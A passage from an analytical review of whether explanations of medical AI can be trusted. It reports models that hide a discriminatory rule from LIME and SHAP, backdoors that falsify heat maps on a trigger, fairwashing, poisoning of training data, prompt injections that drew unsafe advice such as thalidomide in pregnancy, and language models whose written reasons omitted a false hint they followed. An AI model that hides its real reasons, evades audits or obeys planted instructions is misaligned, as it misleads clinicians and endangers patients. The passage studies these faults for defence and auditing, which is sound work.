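Redundant inputs make it possible to change a model's explanation without changing its scores. In an example from Anders and colleagues, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 for income. Any list of important features would expose the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Adding $1{,}000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score changes no applicant's result, because the term is always zero, but the weights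 become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. For a man whose rescaled income is 1, multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. The two financial terms almost cancel, but an explanation that ranks features by size puts both far ahead of gender. Researchers use the term fairwashing for making a biased model look fair through its explanations.

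Health records also contain entries that determine one another, such as a temperature stored in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. An auditor who could read the bank's formula would notice the enormous weights of opposite sign, but in a deep network the same cancellation could be spread across millions of parameters.

Anders and colleagues manipulated networks by minimising a sum like the one Dombrowski and colleagues had used to alter images, but they changed the network's parameters instead of the images. The target explanation was a picture of the number 42. They tested this on three standard collections of small images, showing handwritten digits, clothes, and animals and vehicles. The resulting explanation maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, and the networks' accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single manipulated network produced misleading explanations with gradient maps,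 gradients multiplied by the input and Integrated Gradients, so comparing the three would not have exposed the manipulation.

The experiments used no medical images. Chest X-rays may be easier to exploit than everyday photographs because they share a similar layout and so vary in fewer directions, but this is a guess based on the theorem. The same theory suggests a defence: keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along the data manifold.

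### Models that answer differently when LIME or SHAP asks

LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so the vendor needs another way to exploit the space outside the data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes one. Both methods use altered copies of records, many of which describe impossible patients. A vendor can therefore build a model that first detects whether a record looks real. The model then applies the rule the vendor wants to hide to real records, and a harmless rule to synthetic ones. The detector is not hard to train, because the vendor can make as many synthetic examples as it likes by running the explanation software.

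Take a hypothetical insurer whose claims model approves an expensive treatment for every patient on a premium plan and refuses it to everyone else, however ill they are. An auditor uses LIME to explain one refusal, and LIME generates 1,000 altered copies of the patient's record. The detector recognises 950 of them as synthetic, and the model approves these if the illness is severe. It mistakes the other 50 for real patients and decides them by insurance status. Suppose for simplicity that severity and insurance status are each coded 0 or 1, that they vary independently in the copies, and that recognition depends on neither. The average output is then

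$$0.95 \times \text{severe illness} + 0.05 \times \text{premium plan}$$

and LIME's weighted sum will have roughly these coefficients. The auditor sees a model in which severity counts 19 times as much as insurance status. For real patients, severity counts for nothing and insurance status decides everything.

The 50 mistakes have a disproportionate effect, because LIME gives extra weight to copies that closely resemble the original, and those are probably the hardest to recognise as synthetic. If each of the 50 counted three times as much as the others, the coefficient for insurance status would rise to $150 / 1{,}100$, or about 0.14. The detector can also mistake a real patient for a synthetic one. That patient gets a fair decision, which costs the insurer money but doesn't expose it.

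Slack and colleagues tested the idea on two criminal justice datasets and one of German credit applicants. In Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, a second team rebuilt the attack on the same data with the same set-up. The models decided by race in the criminal justice data and by gender in the credit data. The harmless rule used one or two decoy features, which were artificial in the criminal justice data and a combination of existing features in the credit data. The team then counted how often each explanation method ranked the hidden feature or a decoy as the most important:

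| Data and number of decoys | LIME: hidden feature first | LIME: decoy first | SHAP: hidden feature first | SHAP: decoy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, one | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS (reoffending), one | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 90.9% |
| COMPAS, two | 0.3% | 91.8% | 35.0% | 41.2% |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0% | 99.5% | 4.0% | 87.0% |
| Communities and Crime, two | 0% | 89.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

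The attack usually kept the hidden feature out of first place, but SHAP often still ranked it second. SHAP ranked race second in 55 per cent of the COMPAS cases when the attack used one decoy, and gender second in 40 per cent of the credit cases. An auditor who treated any influence of race or gender as a warning would often have found one. LIME was easier to fool. It ranked race second in 23.1 per cent of the one-decoy COMPAS cases and gender second in only 1 per cent of the credit cases.

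Neither the original experiments nor the 2026 repetition ran the attack on clinical records. Rawal and colleagues did use a diabetes dataset, but for other tests. The mechanism should carry over to clinical records, because they have many strongly related entries and altering a copy of a record easily breaks the relations between them. It is harder to guess how well a detector would work on a real hospital's records, because their gaps and typing errors may make them more difficult to tell from synthetic ones.

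### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. It resembles a shortcut, such as relying on the corner marker on a portable X-ray, but is deliberate. The trigger can be a change to the file or something that occurs naturally, such as a pen mark on the skin, in which case nobody has to edit the patient's image.

Fang and Choromanska built a backdoor that changes a model's heat map but keeps its prediction. They believed it was the first of its kind, since most backdoors change the prediction. They used a 121-layer network of the same type as CheXNet, trained on chest X-rays to recognise fourteen conditions. The trigger was a simulated Moiré pattern, the wavy stripes that appear in photographs of screens. An extra training term kept the heat map unchanged for ordinary images, but for striped images it either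 pulled the map towards the border or lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest.

The network's AUROC on ordinary images was 0.837 before the manipulation and 0.822 to 0.837 afterwards, depending on the version. On images with stripes it went from 0.818 to between 0.809 and 0.825. The maps changed as follows:

| Explanation method | Aim of the backdoor | Correct maps without the trigger | False maps with the trigger | False maps after smoothing the image |
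|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Border | 99.9% | 83.7% | 17.5% |
| Grad-CAM | Away from original | 91.3% | 88.0% | 53.8% |
| Gradient | Border | 99.0% | 75.0% | 19.6% |
| Gradient | Away from original | 94.0% | 63.1% | 27.1% |
| VisualBackProp | Border | 100% | 94.0% | 15.7% |
| VisualBackProp | Away from original | 100% | 99.2% | 73.7% |

VisualBackProp traces relevance back through the network's feature maps without using gradients, so the weakness isn't confined to gradient methods. The percentages depend on how far a map had to move before the team counted it as false. The team compared results and then set a separate threshold for each method and aim, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

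Fang and Choromanska conclude that existing defences against backdoors are ineffective here. Many of those defences look for a trigger that changes the prediction, and this one doesn't. But two defences partly worked in their own tests on chest X-rays. Smoothing the image, which blurs the stripes, removed most of the false maps in the three versions that aimed at the border, and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. Another defence, which groups images by the activity they cause inside the network, clearly separated images with stripes from those without in four of the eight versions they tried on this network. This only works if the hospital has some images with the trigger to examine.

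They also reversed the scheme, so that the network produced correct maps only when the trigger was present. In one version for Grad-CAM on chest X-rays, 99.9 per cent of maps were correct with the trigger and 77.9 per cent were false without it. They present the trigger as a security key that reserves the explanations for authorised users. A dishonest vendor could use the same design to give an inspector accurate maps and everyone else false ones.

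#### Whether heat maps reveal a trigger

If a backdoor changes the diagnosis but does not tamper with the explanation, a heat map might reveal the backdoor by highlighting its trigger. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars tested this on brain MRI scans and photographs of skin lesions in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (2026). In each experiment, they planted a trigger in a tenth of the training images for a class and trained a 50-layer network.

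The first trigger was almost invisible. MRI slices have a black background, and the team made every black pixel one step brighter in some tumour-free slices and labelled those slices as tumours. The network then reported a tumour in every tumour-free test slice with the trigger, while its accuracy on the test set was 100 per cent. Two networks with other designs were equally vulnerable. Rescaling each image so that its darkest pixel is zero can erase this trigger, and many hospitals' software already does something similar.

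Plain gradient saliency highlighted the altered background. Guided Grad-CAM and the gradient multiplied by the input highlighted other parts of the image instead. The latter missed the background because multiplying by the value of a nearly black pixel gives it a score close to zero. A hospital that relied on either of these two methods alone would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

Plain saliency also highlighted some of the background in a scan with a real tumour and no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues interpret this as the network checking for the trigger. If they are right, a hospital might notice a backdoor before anyone used it. But they describe only one such image and don't compare its saliency map with one from an untampered network, which might also have highlighted some background.

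The second trigger warped the whole MRI slice slightly. It succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts, and the explanations were inconclusive. When the team restored pixels to an image in the order that each map ranked them, the network's output changed erratically. The trigger overlapped the anatomy, so a map was unlikely to distinguish them. The third trigger was pen marks on skin photographs. The team labelled 335 pen-marked photographs as malignant, although 294 of them showed benign lesions. The network learned the association, with a success rate of 96 per cent, and all three explanation methods highlighted the marks.

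Heat maps can therefore reveal a trigger that is visible and located away from the disease. Whether they revealed a diffuse trigger depended on the method. The researchers also knew what they had planted, which a dermatologist would not. They did not design these backdoors to control the heat map. Fang and Choromanska's extra term could in principle keep the map on the brain while the model based its diagnosis on the background, but neither study combined the two attacks.

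### Explaining a model from its real decisions

One way to counter the attack on LIME and SHAP is to avoid querying the model about impossible patients. Some versions of SHAP do this by generating only realistic altered copies, others by using a model of which features cause which. Rawal and colleagues object that both approaches are harder than the original problem, since the first requires estimating how all the features are distributed together and the second requires a causal model of the data. Filling in values realistically can also assign importance to an input that the model ignores, as in the example of creatinine and urea.

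Their own method, Rule of Thumb, makes no new queries at all. It takes a set of real records and the decisions that the model has already made on them, and learns to predict those decisions from incomplete information. For a random subset $J$ of the features, it fits

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(G + \sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j)\Big)$$

where $C(x)$ is the model's output, $G$ is a constant and $F$ turns the sum into a probability. The training hides different features each time, so each $f_j$ has to be useful whichever others are missing. The value $f_j(x_j)$ is the importance of feature $j$ for that patient. A detector for synthetic records is useless against this method, because it never sees one.

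On the ten models from the repeated attack, Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first for every record in the credit and COMPAS data, and for 89.5 to 91 per cent of records in the Communities and Crime data. It never ranked a decoy first. It did much better than LIME and SHAP, but the test was easy. On real records these models decided by race or gender alone, so a simple table of decisions by race or gender would also have exposed them. Rawal and colleagues built the attacks to deceive LIME and SHAP, and did not design one against their own method. They call Rule of Thumb invulnerable to adversarial attacks in one place and only to certain attacks in another, and the experiment supports only the narrower claim.

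An opponent who knew about Rule of Thumb could exploit the fact that it measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, which differs from whether the model uses it. Suppose that all the insurer's premium patients go to private hospitals and nobody else does. The claims model uses insurance status only. Code premium plan, private hospital and approval as 1, and their opposites as −1, and let the method hide each feature half the time. Since the two features always agree, they get the same weight $a$. When one is visible, the other is visible half the time as well, so in the method's linear version the best weight satisfies

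$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}a = 1, \qquad a = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Both features get an importance of two-thirds. Without having to change the model, the insurer can say that the model favours certain hospitals because of their results.

The method also depends on which decisions the auditor receives. If the insurer selects the records, it can leave out the most revealing ones. And if a backdoor's trigger appears in none of the records, the backdoor can't influence the explanation, because it affected none of those decisions.

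### Choosing the most flattering of several honest explanations

All the manipulations described so far leave something in the model that honest training would not have put there. A vendor can also get a misleading explanation from an honestly trained model by running several accepted explanation methods and showing the doctor the result that looks best.

Attribution methods often disagree, which leaves plenty of explanations to choose from. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations put the features in the same order. They also cite a proof that no feature attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties at once, so better software won't remove the disagreement.

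Rawal and colleagues describe a model trained on diabetes data that gives a 30-year-old with a glucose level of 99 and a body mass index of 34 a 23.5 per cent probability of diabetes. Both SHAP and Rule of Thumb rank glucose as the most important feature and show it lowering the probability. They differ on the patient's age, which raises the probability according to SHAP and lowers it according to Rule of Thumb. Both answers are valid, because SHAP measures how the output changes when age changes and Rule of Thumb measures what we learn about the output from knowing the age. A vendor who expected doctors to find SHAP's answer odd for a 30-year-old could show them Rule of Thumb's instead.

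Even a change in how the software stores an image can change the explanation. Anders and colleagues describe an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues that added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel the effect. The network's outputs stayed the same, but some explanations changed. For example, if an explanation method multiplies the gradient by the input, a black pixel with value 0 and a gradient of 2 scores $0 \times 2 = 0$. If the software stores black as 1 and the first layer is adjusted to compensate, the same pixel scores $1 \times 2 = 2$. A developer might choose either convention without intending to mislead.

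The choice widens further when outsiders can't query the model. To find out what drove Amazon's product rankings, journalists at The Markup trained a mimic, a second model that imitates the first, and used SHAP to explain the mimic. When Rawal and colleagues repeated the work, they found several mimics that were right about 70 per cent of the time but worked differently inside. In the journalists' mimic, whether Amazon owned the brand accounted for 85 per cent of the total importance. In another mimic of the same type and accuracy, it accounted for 26 per cent, and a column of random numbers accounted for 23 per cent. An insurer accused of deciding claims by insurance status could likewise respond to an auditor's mimic by presenting an equally accurate one in which insurance status mattered less.

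If a vendor produced ten explanations by different methods, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of looking reassuring, the probability that at least one did would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. Real methods share many assumptions, so the true figure would be lower, but the vendor can also produce more explanations to choose from by varying the reference patient, the amount of smoothing and the colour scale.

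Intent is much harder to prove when a vendor chooses among explanation methods than when it manipulates the model. If a vendor trained a network with a second term for the heat map, that term is in the training code, and a detector for synthetic records has no innocent purpose in a claims model. But someone who tried ten methods and published one may sincerely believe that the other nine were broken because their maps missed the lesion. An independent expert who reran the published method on the same model would get the same map and find nothing wrong. Leaving out the other nine maps misleads the doctor, who sees only the published one and cannot know the others existed. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the assumptions behind each attribution, which would help readers see that other choices were possible. Readers still would not know how many methods the vendor had tried, unless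 it had committed to one before seeing the results.

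## Written explanations from medical language models

Language models explain their answers in sentences, which seem easier to check than a heat map because a doctor can see whether they cite the right symptoms and draw a sensible conclusion from them. The same model writes both the answer and the reasons. This makes the attacks described so far less applicable, because there is no separate explanation method to manipulate, but anything that influences the model can shape both at once.

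### Why a sound rationale can accompany an answer reached another way

Let $q$ be the description of a case, $r$ the reasons a model writes and $a$ its answer. If the reasons come first, the probability of the whole response is

$$P(r, a \mid q) = P(r \mid q)\; P(a \mid q, r)$$

The last factor depends on $q$ as well as $r$ because the case description is still part of the model's input when it computes the answer. The answer may therefore come directly from the description. In the extreme case, $P(a \mid q, r) = P(a \mid q)$, and the model would have given the same answer after writing different reasons.

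The reasons can still be medically excellent. A model trained on textbooks and exam commentaries has learned what text usually follows the name of a disease. If an exam question was in its training data and it reproduces the answer from memory, it can still write the standard textbook explanation, which would describe the disease correctly but misstate how the model reached its answer. This could well happen with MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, because MedQA is older than every model in the two studies below that use it.

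### Removing the evidence that a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote a phrase from the question word for word. The team then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they counted the step that quoted the phrase as causal.

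| Model | Correct on full questions | Correct with one phrase removed | Steps whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 78% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% |

About nine in ten steps therefore made no difference on their own. Afolabi and colleagues also claim that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, and take this as a sign that the models made up their reasons afterwards. But the claim compares two rates with very different bases. For GPT-5, removals spoiled the answer 5 per cent of the time on the 92 questions it had got right, and corrected it 31 per cent of the time on the 8 it had got wrong. Over all 100 questions, that gives

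$$0.92 \times 0.05 \approx 0.046 \text{ harmed}, \qquad 0.08 \times 0.31 \approx 0.025 \text{ helped}$$

Removals hurt almost twice as often as they helped, so accuracy fell. The same calculation gives a net loss for the other two models. The 31 per cent figure is also based on eight questions, and GPT-5 might have changed some of those answers if the team had asked the same questions again.

The 10 per cent figure also has a problem, because blanking out a phrase can leave the same fact elsewhere in the text. In the study's worked example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. The team blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. The model could therefore have relied on that fact and still given the same answer.

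Redundancy can hide the influence of evidence even when the removal is clean. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever at least two of three clues are present, and a patient has all three. Removing any one clue leaves two, so the diagnosis stands. An explanation that cites all three is faithful, but a test that removes one clue at a time gives it a score of zero. SHAP would credit each clue with a third of the diagnosis, relative to a patient with none. Removing clues in pairs would also reveal their influence.

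Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single removals miss such interactions and call their figure a lower bound. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a review of ways to grade clinical reasoning, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the same objection. They found no other clinical study that tests reasoning steps by removing them, and they warn that a changed answer doesn't by itself prove the original explanation faithful. Afolabi's team altered the question, not the written reasoning, so a changed answer shows that a fact in the question mattered, but not whether the sentence about that fact in the model's reasoning played any part.

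### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Removing cited evidence can't uncover an influence that the model failed to cite. To look for one, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question that named one of the options as correct. When the line was true, the models got 99 or 100 per cent of the questions right. When it was false, the results were as follows:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a false hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
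|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who names the correct answer may know it. The explanations are at fault because GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for options they would mostly have rejected without the hint, and didn't mention that the hint had changed their answers. This is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the removal test, because redundancy can't explain it.

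The true figures may be slightly above zero. The team searched the explanations with software that recognises set phrases, which would have missed unusual wording, although spot checks agreed with its results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also generate a longer working text before they answer, but the team graded only the two to four sentences it had asked for. The hint may have appeared in the working text, but a doctor normally relies on the final explanation.

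Claude followed false hints about equally often whether it mentioned them (80.4 per cent) or not (79.6 per cent). Mentioning the hints did not make Claude harder to mislead, but it would let a reader discount answers that openly relied on them.

One cue, the position of the correct answer, had no effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three solved examples in which the correct option was always B, then asked a question whose correct answer was not B. The models chose B only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Earlier research had found that answer position could sway language models, and the team suggests that newer models are more robust or that MedQA is too easy to reveal the weakness. No explanation mentioned position, and none needed to, because position had not influenced the answers.

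### Whether correct answers have less faithful explanations

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six smaller or older models on 150 MedQA questions and came to a more surprising conclusion. They used three measures. The Explanation Stability Index is the average similarity of a model's written reasoning over ten runs of the same question. The Perturbation Stability Score records how often the answer survives a rewording of the question. The most important measure is the Causal Faithfulness Score. The model names up to five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the team removes each from the question in turn:

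$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

The average score was 0.233. It was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them in clinical language. They also found that scores were lower when a model gave the same answer more consistently (correlation −0.466).

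Chance alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that removing a concept has no effect, and that the model picks option $k$ with probability $p_k$ each time it runs. The answer will still change with probability

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

A model that gives one answer 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent will appear to react to a removal in 9.5 per cent of cases. If its answers split 60 to 40, the figure is 48 per cent. Models probably answer less consistently on the questions they get wrong, so wrong answers would score higher even if none of the cited concepts mattered.

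Bolla and colleagues measured this instability but did not subtract it. They ran each question ten times and recorded how consistent the answers were. Two runs must disagree at least as often as a single run departs from the model's usual answer, which gives a minimum for the effect of chance:

| Model | Departures from the usual answer | Causal Faithfulness Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
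| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32 billion parameters) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma (27 billion parameters) | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM (8 billion parameters) | 27% | 28% |

If the removal tests were as random as the repeated runs, chance could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score and most of MiniMax's, but only a small part of MedGemma's. The study does not report a control in which the team asked the unaltered question again and counted the changes.

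Redundancy probably contributes too. An easy question tends to contain several clues that point to the same answer, so removing one may not change the answer. MiniMax scored 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones. Correct answers come mostly from easy questions, so a fair test would compare correct and incorrect answers to questions of equal difficulty. With only 23 hard questions, the study could hardly make that comparison.

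In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome among the reasons for its answer. The score counts the syndrome as a genuine cause of that answer. But the model had inferred the syndrome, which the summary of the case never names, so it is unclear what the team removed. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer to the same question after one of three harmless rewordings.

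The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Its design can't show that correct answers have less faithful explanations than wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues say their score may overestimate or underestimate how much a model uses a concept.

Pairs of models agreed on 81.2 per cent of answers but shared only 8.8 per cent of the concepts they cited. Some of the disagreement may be due to wording, and a case can have several valid reasons. Even so, a hospital that asks a second model for confirmation may get the same answer for different reasons, which does not confirm the first model's reasons.

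### Three faults that can look the same

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody has tampered with the patient's record. When somebody has, a bad recommendation can have several causes that require different checks. Suppose a doctor gives a language model a referral letter for a patient with pneumonia who is allergic to penicillin, and the model recommends penicillin.

| Fault | What happened | What the doctor reads | What would expose it |
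|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful reasoning | A cue that the model does not mention, such as the name of the referring clinic, drove the choice | Plausible medical reasons | Changing the cue and asking again |
| Faithful reasoning from a planted falsehood | Someone wrote in the letter that the patient tolerates penicillin, and the model relied on it | The false statement, offered as a reason | Asking the patient or checking another record |
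| Obedience to a planted instruction | Hidden text in the letter told the model to recommend penicillin | Perhaps plausible reasons, with no trace of the instruction | Inspecting everything the model received |

An explanation can faithfully report what drove the output, as the safeguard argument requires, and still mislead the doctor if the output rests on a planted falsehood. It helps only a doctor who doubts the stated fact. A planted instruction is much harder to catch if the explanation is also unfaithful. The false hints show that these faults can overlap: Claude reasoned openly from a falsehood when it followed a hint and mentioned it, while GPT-5's reasoning was also unfaithful when it followed one without mentioning it.

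### False recommendations in discharge notes

In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how language models respond to false medical claims. They sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. Some of the false claims came from social media and public forums, and some from 300 invented cases that doctors had checked. The rest were false recommendations that the team inserted into real hospital discharge notes, one per note. According to Science-Based Medicine, the notes came from critical care units at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, and the models had to judge whether the inserted recommendation was medically correct.

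The models accepted about 32 per cent of the false claims overall, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. The rate was almost 47 per cent for discharge notes and 9 per cent for myths from Reddit. The worst model accepted 63.6 per cent.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the gap to the apparent authority of the source. The comparison alone doesn't establish that, because the claims also differed. A popular myth has probably drawn many published rebuttals, including some in a model's training data, but no one has published a rebuttal of a single wrong instruction in an otherwise accurate note.

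*Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* also provides better evidence, from a test that attached various fallacious arguments to each claim so that only the framing changed. Most fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to disaster, made them more likely to accept it. Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions.

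Omar and colleagues measured whether models accepted false recommendations, but did not test whether the models' explanations were faithful. Even a faithful explanation would offer little protection here. If a model repeats a false recommendation from a discharge note and cites the note, a doctor who checks the note will find the same recommendation there. The doctor can detect the error only through medical knowledge or a separate source. An honest mistake by the doctor who wrote the note would have the same effect as tampering.

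### Instructions planted in a conversation

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to treat these parts differently, but its basic mechanism doesn't separate them. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines it as supplying input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. The user may supply such input directly, or someone else may put it in material that the model later reads. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* notes that the instruction can be invisible to people and may even be inside an image.

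Models also follow bad instructions that are given openly. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models complied up to 100 per cent of the time, even though they had the knowledge to identify the requests as illogical. Giving them better medical facts would therefore not have fixed the problem. With explicit permission to refuse, reminders to recall the facts, and further training, the models rejected nearly all the illogical requests.

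In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a model, half of them with a prompt injection. Twelve scenarios covered unsafe advice, such as taking opioids for a cough or treating nausea in pregnancy with thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. The team ran each scenario three times on each of three lightweight models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The injection came with the patient's third message, and the team judged the recommendation that followed.

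The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4 per cent) and in 4 of the 108 without one (3.7 per cent). With an injection, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it every time, while Claude gave it in 30 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection (69.4 per cent), including 14 of Claude's 36.

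The attack doesn't account for all of that persistence. In the opioid scenarios, the models repeated unsuitable advice at the later turn in 18 of 36 conversations with an injection, but also in 10 of 36 without one. The paper's breakdown by danger level also appears to contain an error, though it doesn't change the overall result. The paper reports success in 33 of 36 conversations for the most dangerous scenarios, but it lists five such scenarios, which makes 45 conversations. The correct figure is probably 42 of 45, which the paper gives for the next level down.

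In October 2025, the team tried the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, using a more refined attack that altered the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini, and in four of five on Claude. No run without an injection produced unsafe advice. With so few runs, the true success rate on GPT-5 could be from about 48 to 100 per cent. Because the attack had also changed, the results don't show whether the newer Claude model resists better or worse than the older one.

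Lee and colleagues did not distinguish between models obeying an instruction and models reasoning from false information. For the most dangerous advice, they gave the models fabricated research and guidelines while also pushing them towards a particular drug, so a model that recommended thalidomide might have followed an instruction, relied on a fake study, or both. They also did not test whether the explanations were faithful. In the October runs, however, the injected material appeared in GPT-5's and Gemini's answers from the first reply, and in Claude's from the second or third. A doctor might have noticed a reference to an unfamiliar study and looked it up, but the simulated patients had no doctor to help them.

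The October attack simulated malicious code in the patient's web browser. Anyone who controls the browser could rewrite the answer on the screen without manipulating the model. An instruction planted in a referral letter or web page that the model retrieves is a more serious threat, because it could come from someone with no access to the patient's device or the hospital's computers. Lee and colleagues discuss this route but did not test it.

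### Images that change the written diagnosis

Vision-language models write their findings from an image, so altering the image can change what they write. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called MedFocusLeak, which they tested on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, MRI scans and skin photographs. The attack changes only background areas, away from the disease, and needs no access to the target model's parameters. In one example, the model's description changed from a possible pigmented lesion to malignant melanoma. In another, the model reported that a brain MRI that had suggested a tumour was completely normal.

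The team scored the attack by multiplying a grade for the wrong diagnosis by the altered image's similarity to the original. Another language model assigned the grade, giving high marks to diagnoses that were wrong but plausible. The combined score was 0.67 for InternVL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, about 0.41 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.34 for MedVLM-R1, a small medical model trained to reason. These scores are not misdiagnosis rates. The comparison with earlier attacks on GPT-5 is unreliable because the paper's text gives 0.225 as the best earlier score, while its results table lists several higher ones.

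Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason resist the attack better. But the models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5 and Gemini may resist it better only because they are less like the models the team used to compute the alterations. The claim that the images would deceive human experts is based on ratings by three medical interns supervised by a senior doctor. Simple defences such as added noise weakened the attack considerably. On BioMedLlama-Vision, another medical model, the grade for the wrong diagnosis fell from 0.68 to about 0.32.

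This attack is hard to assign to one of the three faults. The altered pixels act like a planted falsehood, but no one can see it in the scan, and the study did not test whether the written findings reflect what drove the diagnosis. Prose has an advantage over a heat map here, because any radiologist can check a report of a normal brain against the scan.

### Falsehoods and instructions from the model's own makers

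Whoever trains or configures a language model can plant the same things more permanently. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) showed in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that false medical facts can be put into the model itself. A study in *Nature Medicine*, summarised by NYU Langone, found that corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data with misinformation, or 10,000 words in every billion, significantly increased the risk of medical harm. An outsider could supply the misinformation by publishing false articles online, since developers collect much of their training text from the web.

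A model corrupted in this way may explain itself faithfully. It would give the false fact as a reason, and a doctor who knew better could object. A vendor's hidden instruction, such as one to favour a particular painkiller, is more troubling because the model's explanations might not mention it. In the hint experiment, a single added line changed most of the answers, and two of the three models never mentioned the line. None of these studies tested whether a model's explanations would disclose a vendor's instruction, so this is an inference from a similar case.

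### Which models the evidence covers

The most capable models in these tests are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all from 2025. None of these studies includes the newer models their makers have since released. Lee and colleagues' main experiment used lightweight models that were already dated when the paper appeared, and Bolla and colleagues' study of September 2026 still included GPT-4o-mini.

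The percentages may not hold for current models. Answer position seems to have lost its influence between 2023 and 2025, and Chen and colleagues greatly reduced one kind of compliance by further training. But the flagship models of 2025 still followed false hints and injected instructions most of the time. A hospital can run the hint test on its own model at little cost and without access to the model's parameters. The test needs only 100 questions, each asked once with a false hint and once without.

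## What clinicians do when an explanation misleads them

Premise 4 of the safeguard argument is that clinicians can tell from an explanation when an output is wrong, and act accordingly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, makes this less likely. Researchers test the premise by planting errors in the advice and counting how often doctors follow them. Doctors also make mistakes on their own, so a wrong answer after wrong advice doesn't prove that the advice caused it. The count is therefore easiest to interpret if doctors also judge some cases without advice.

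### Heat maps of a biased model

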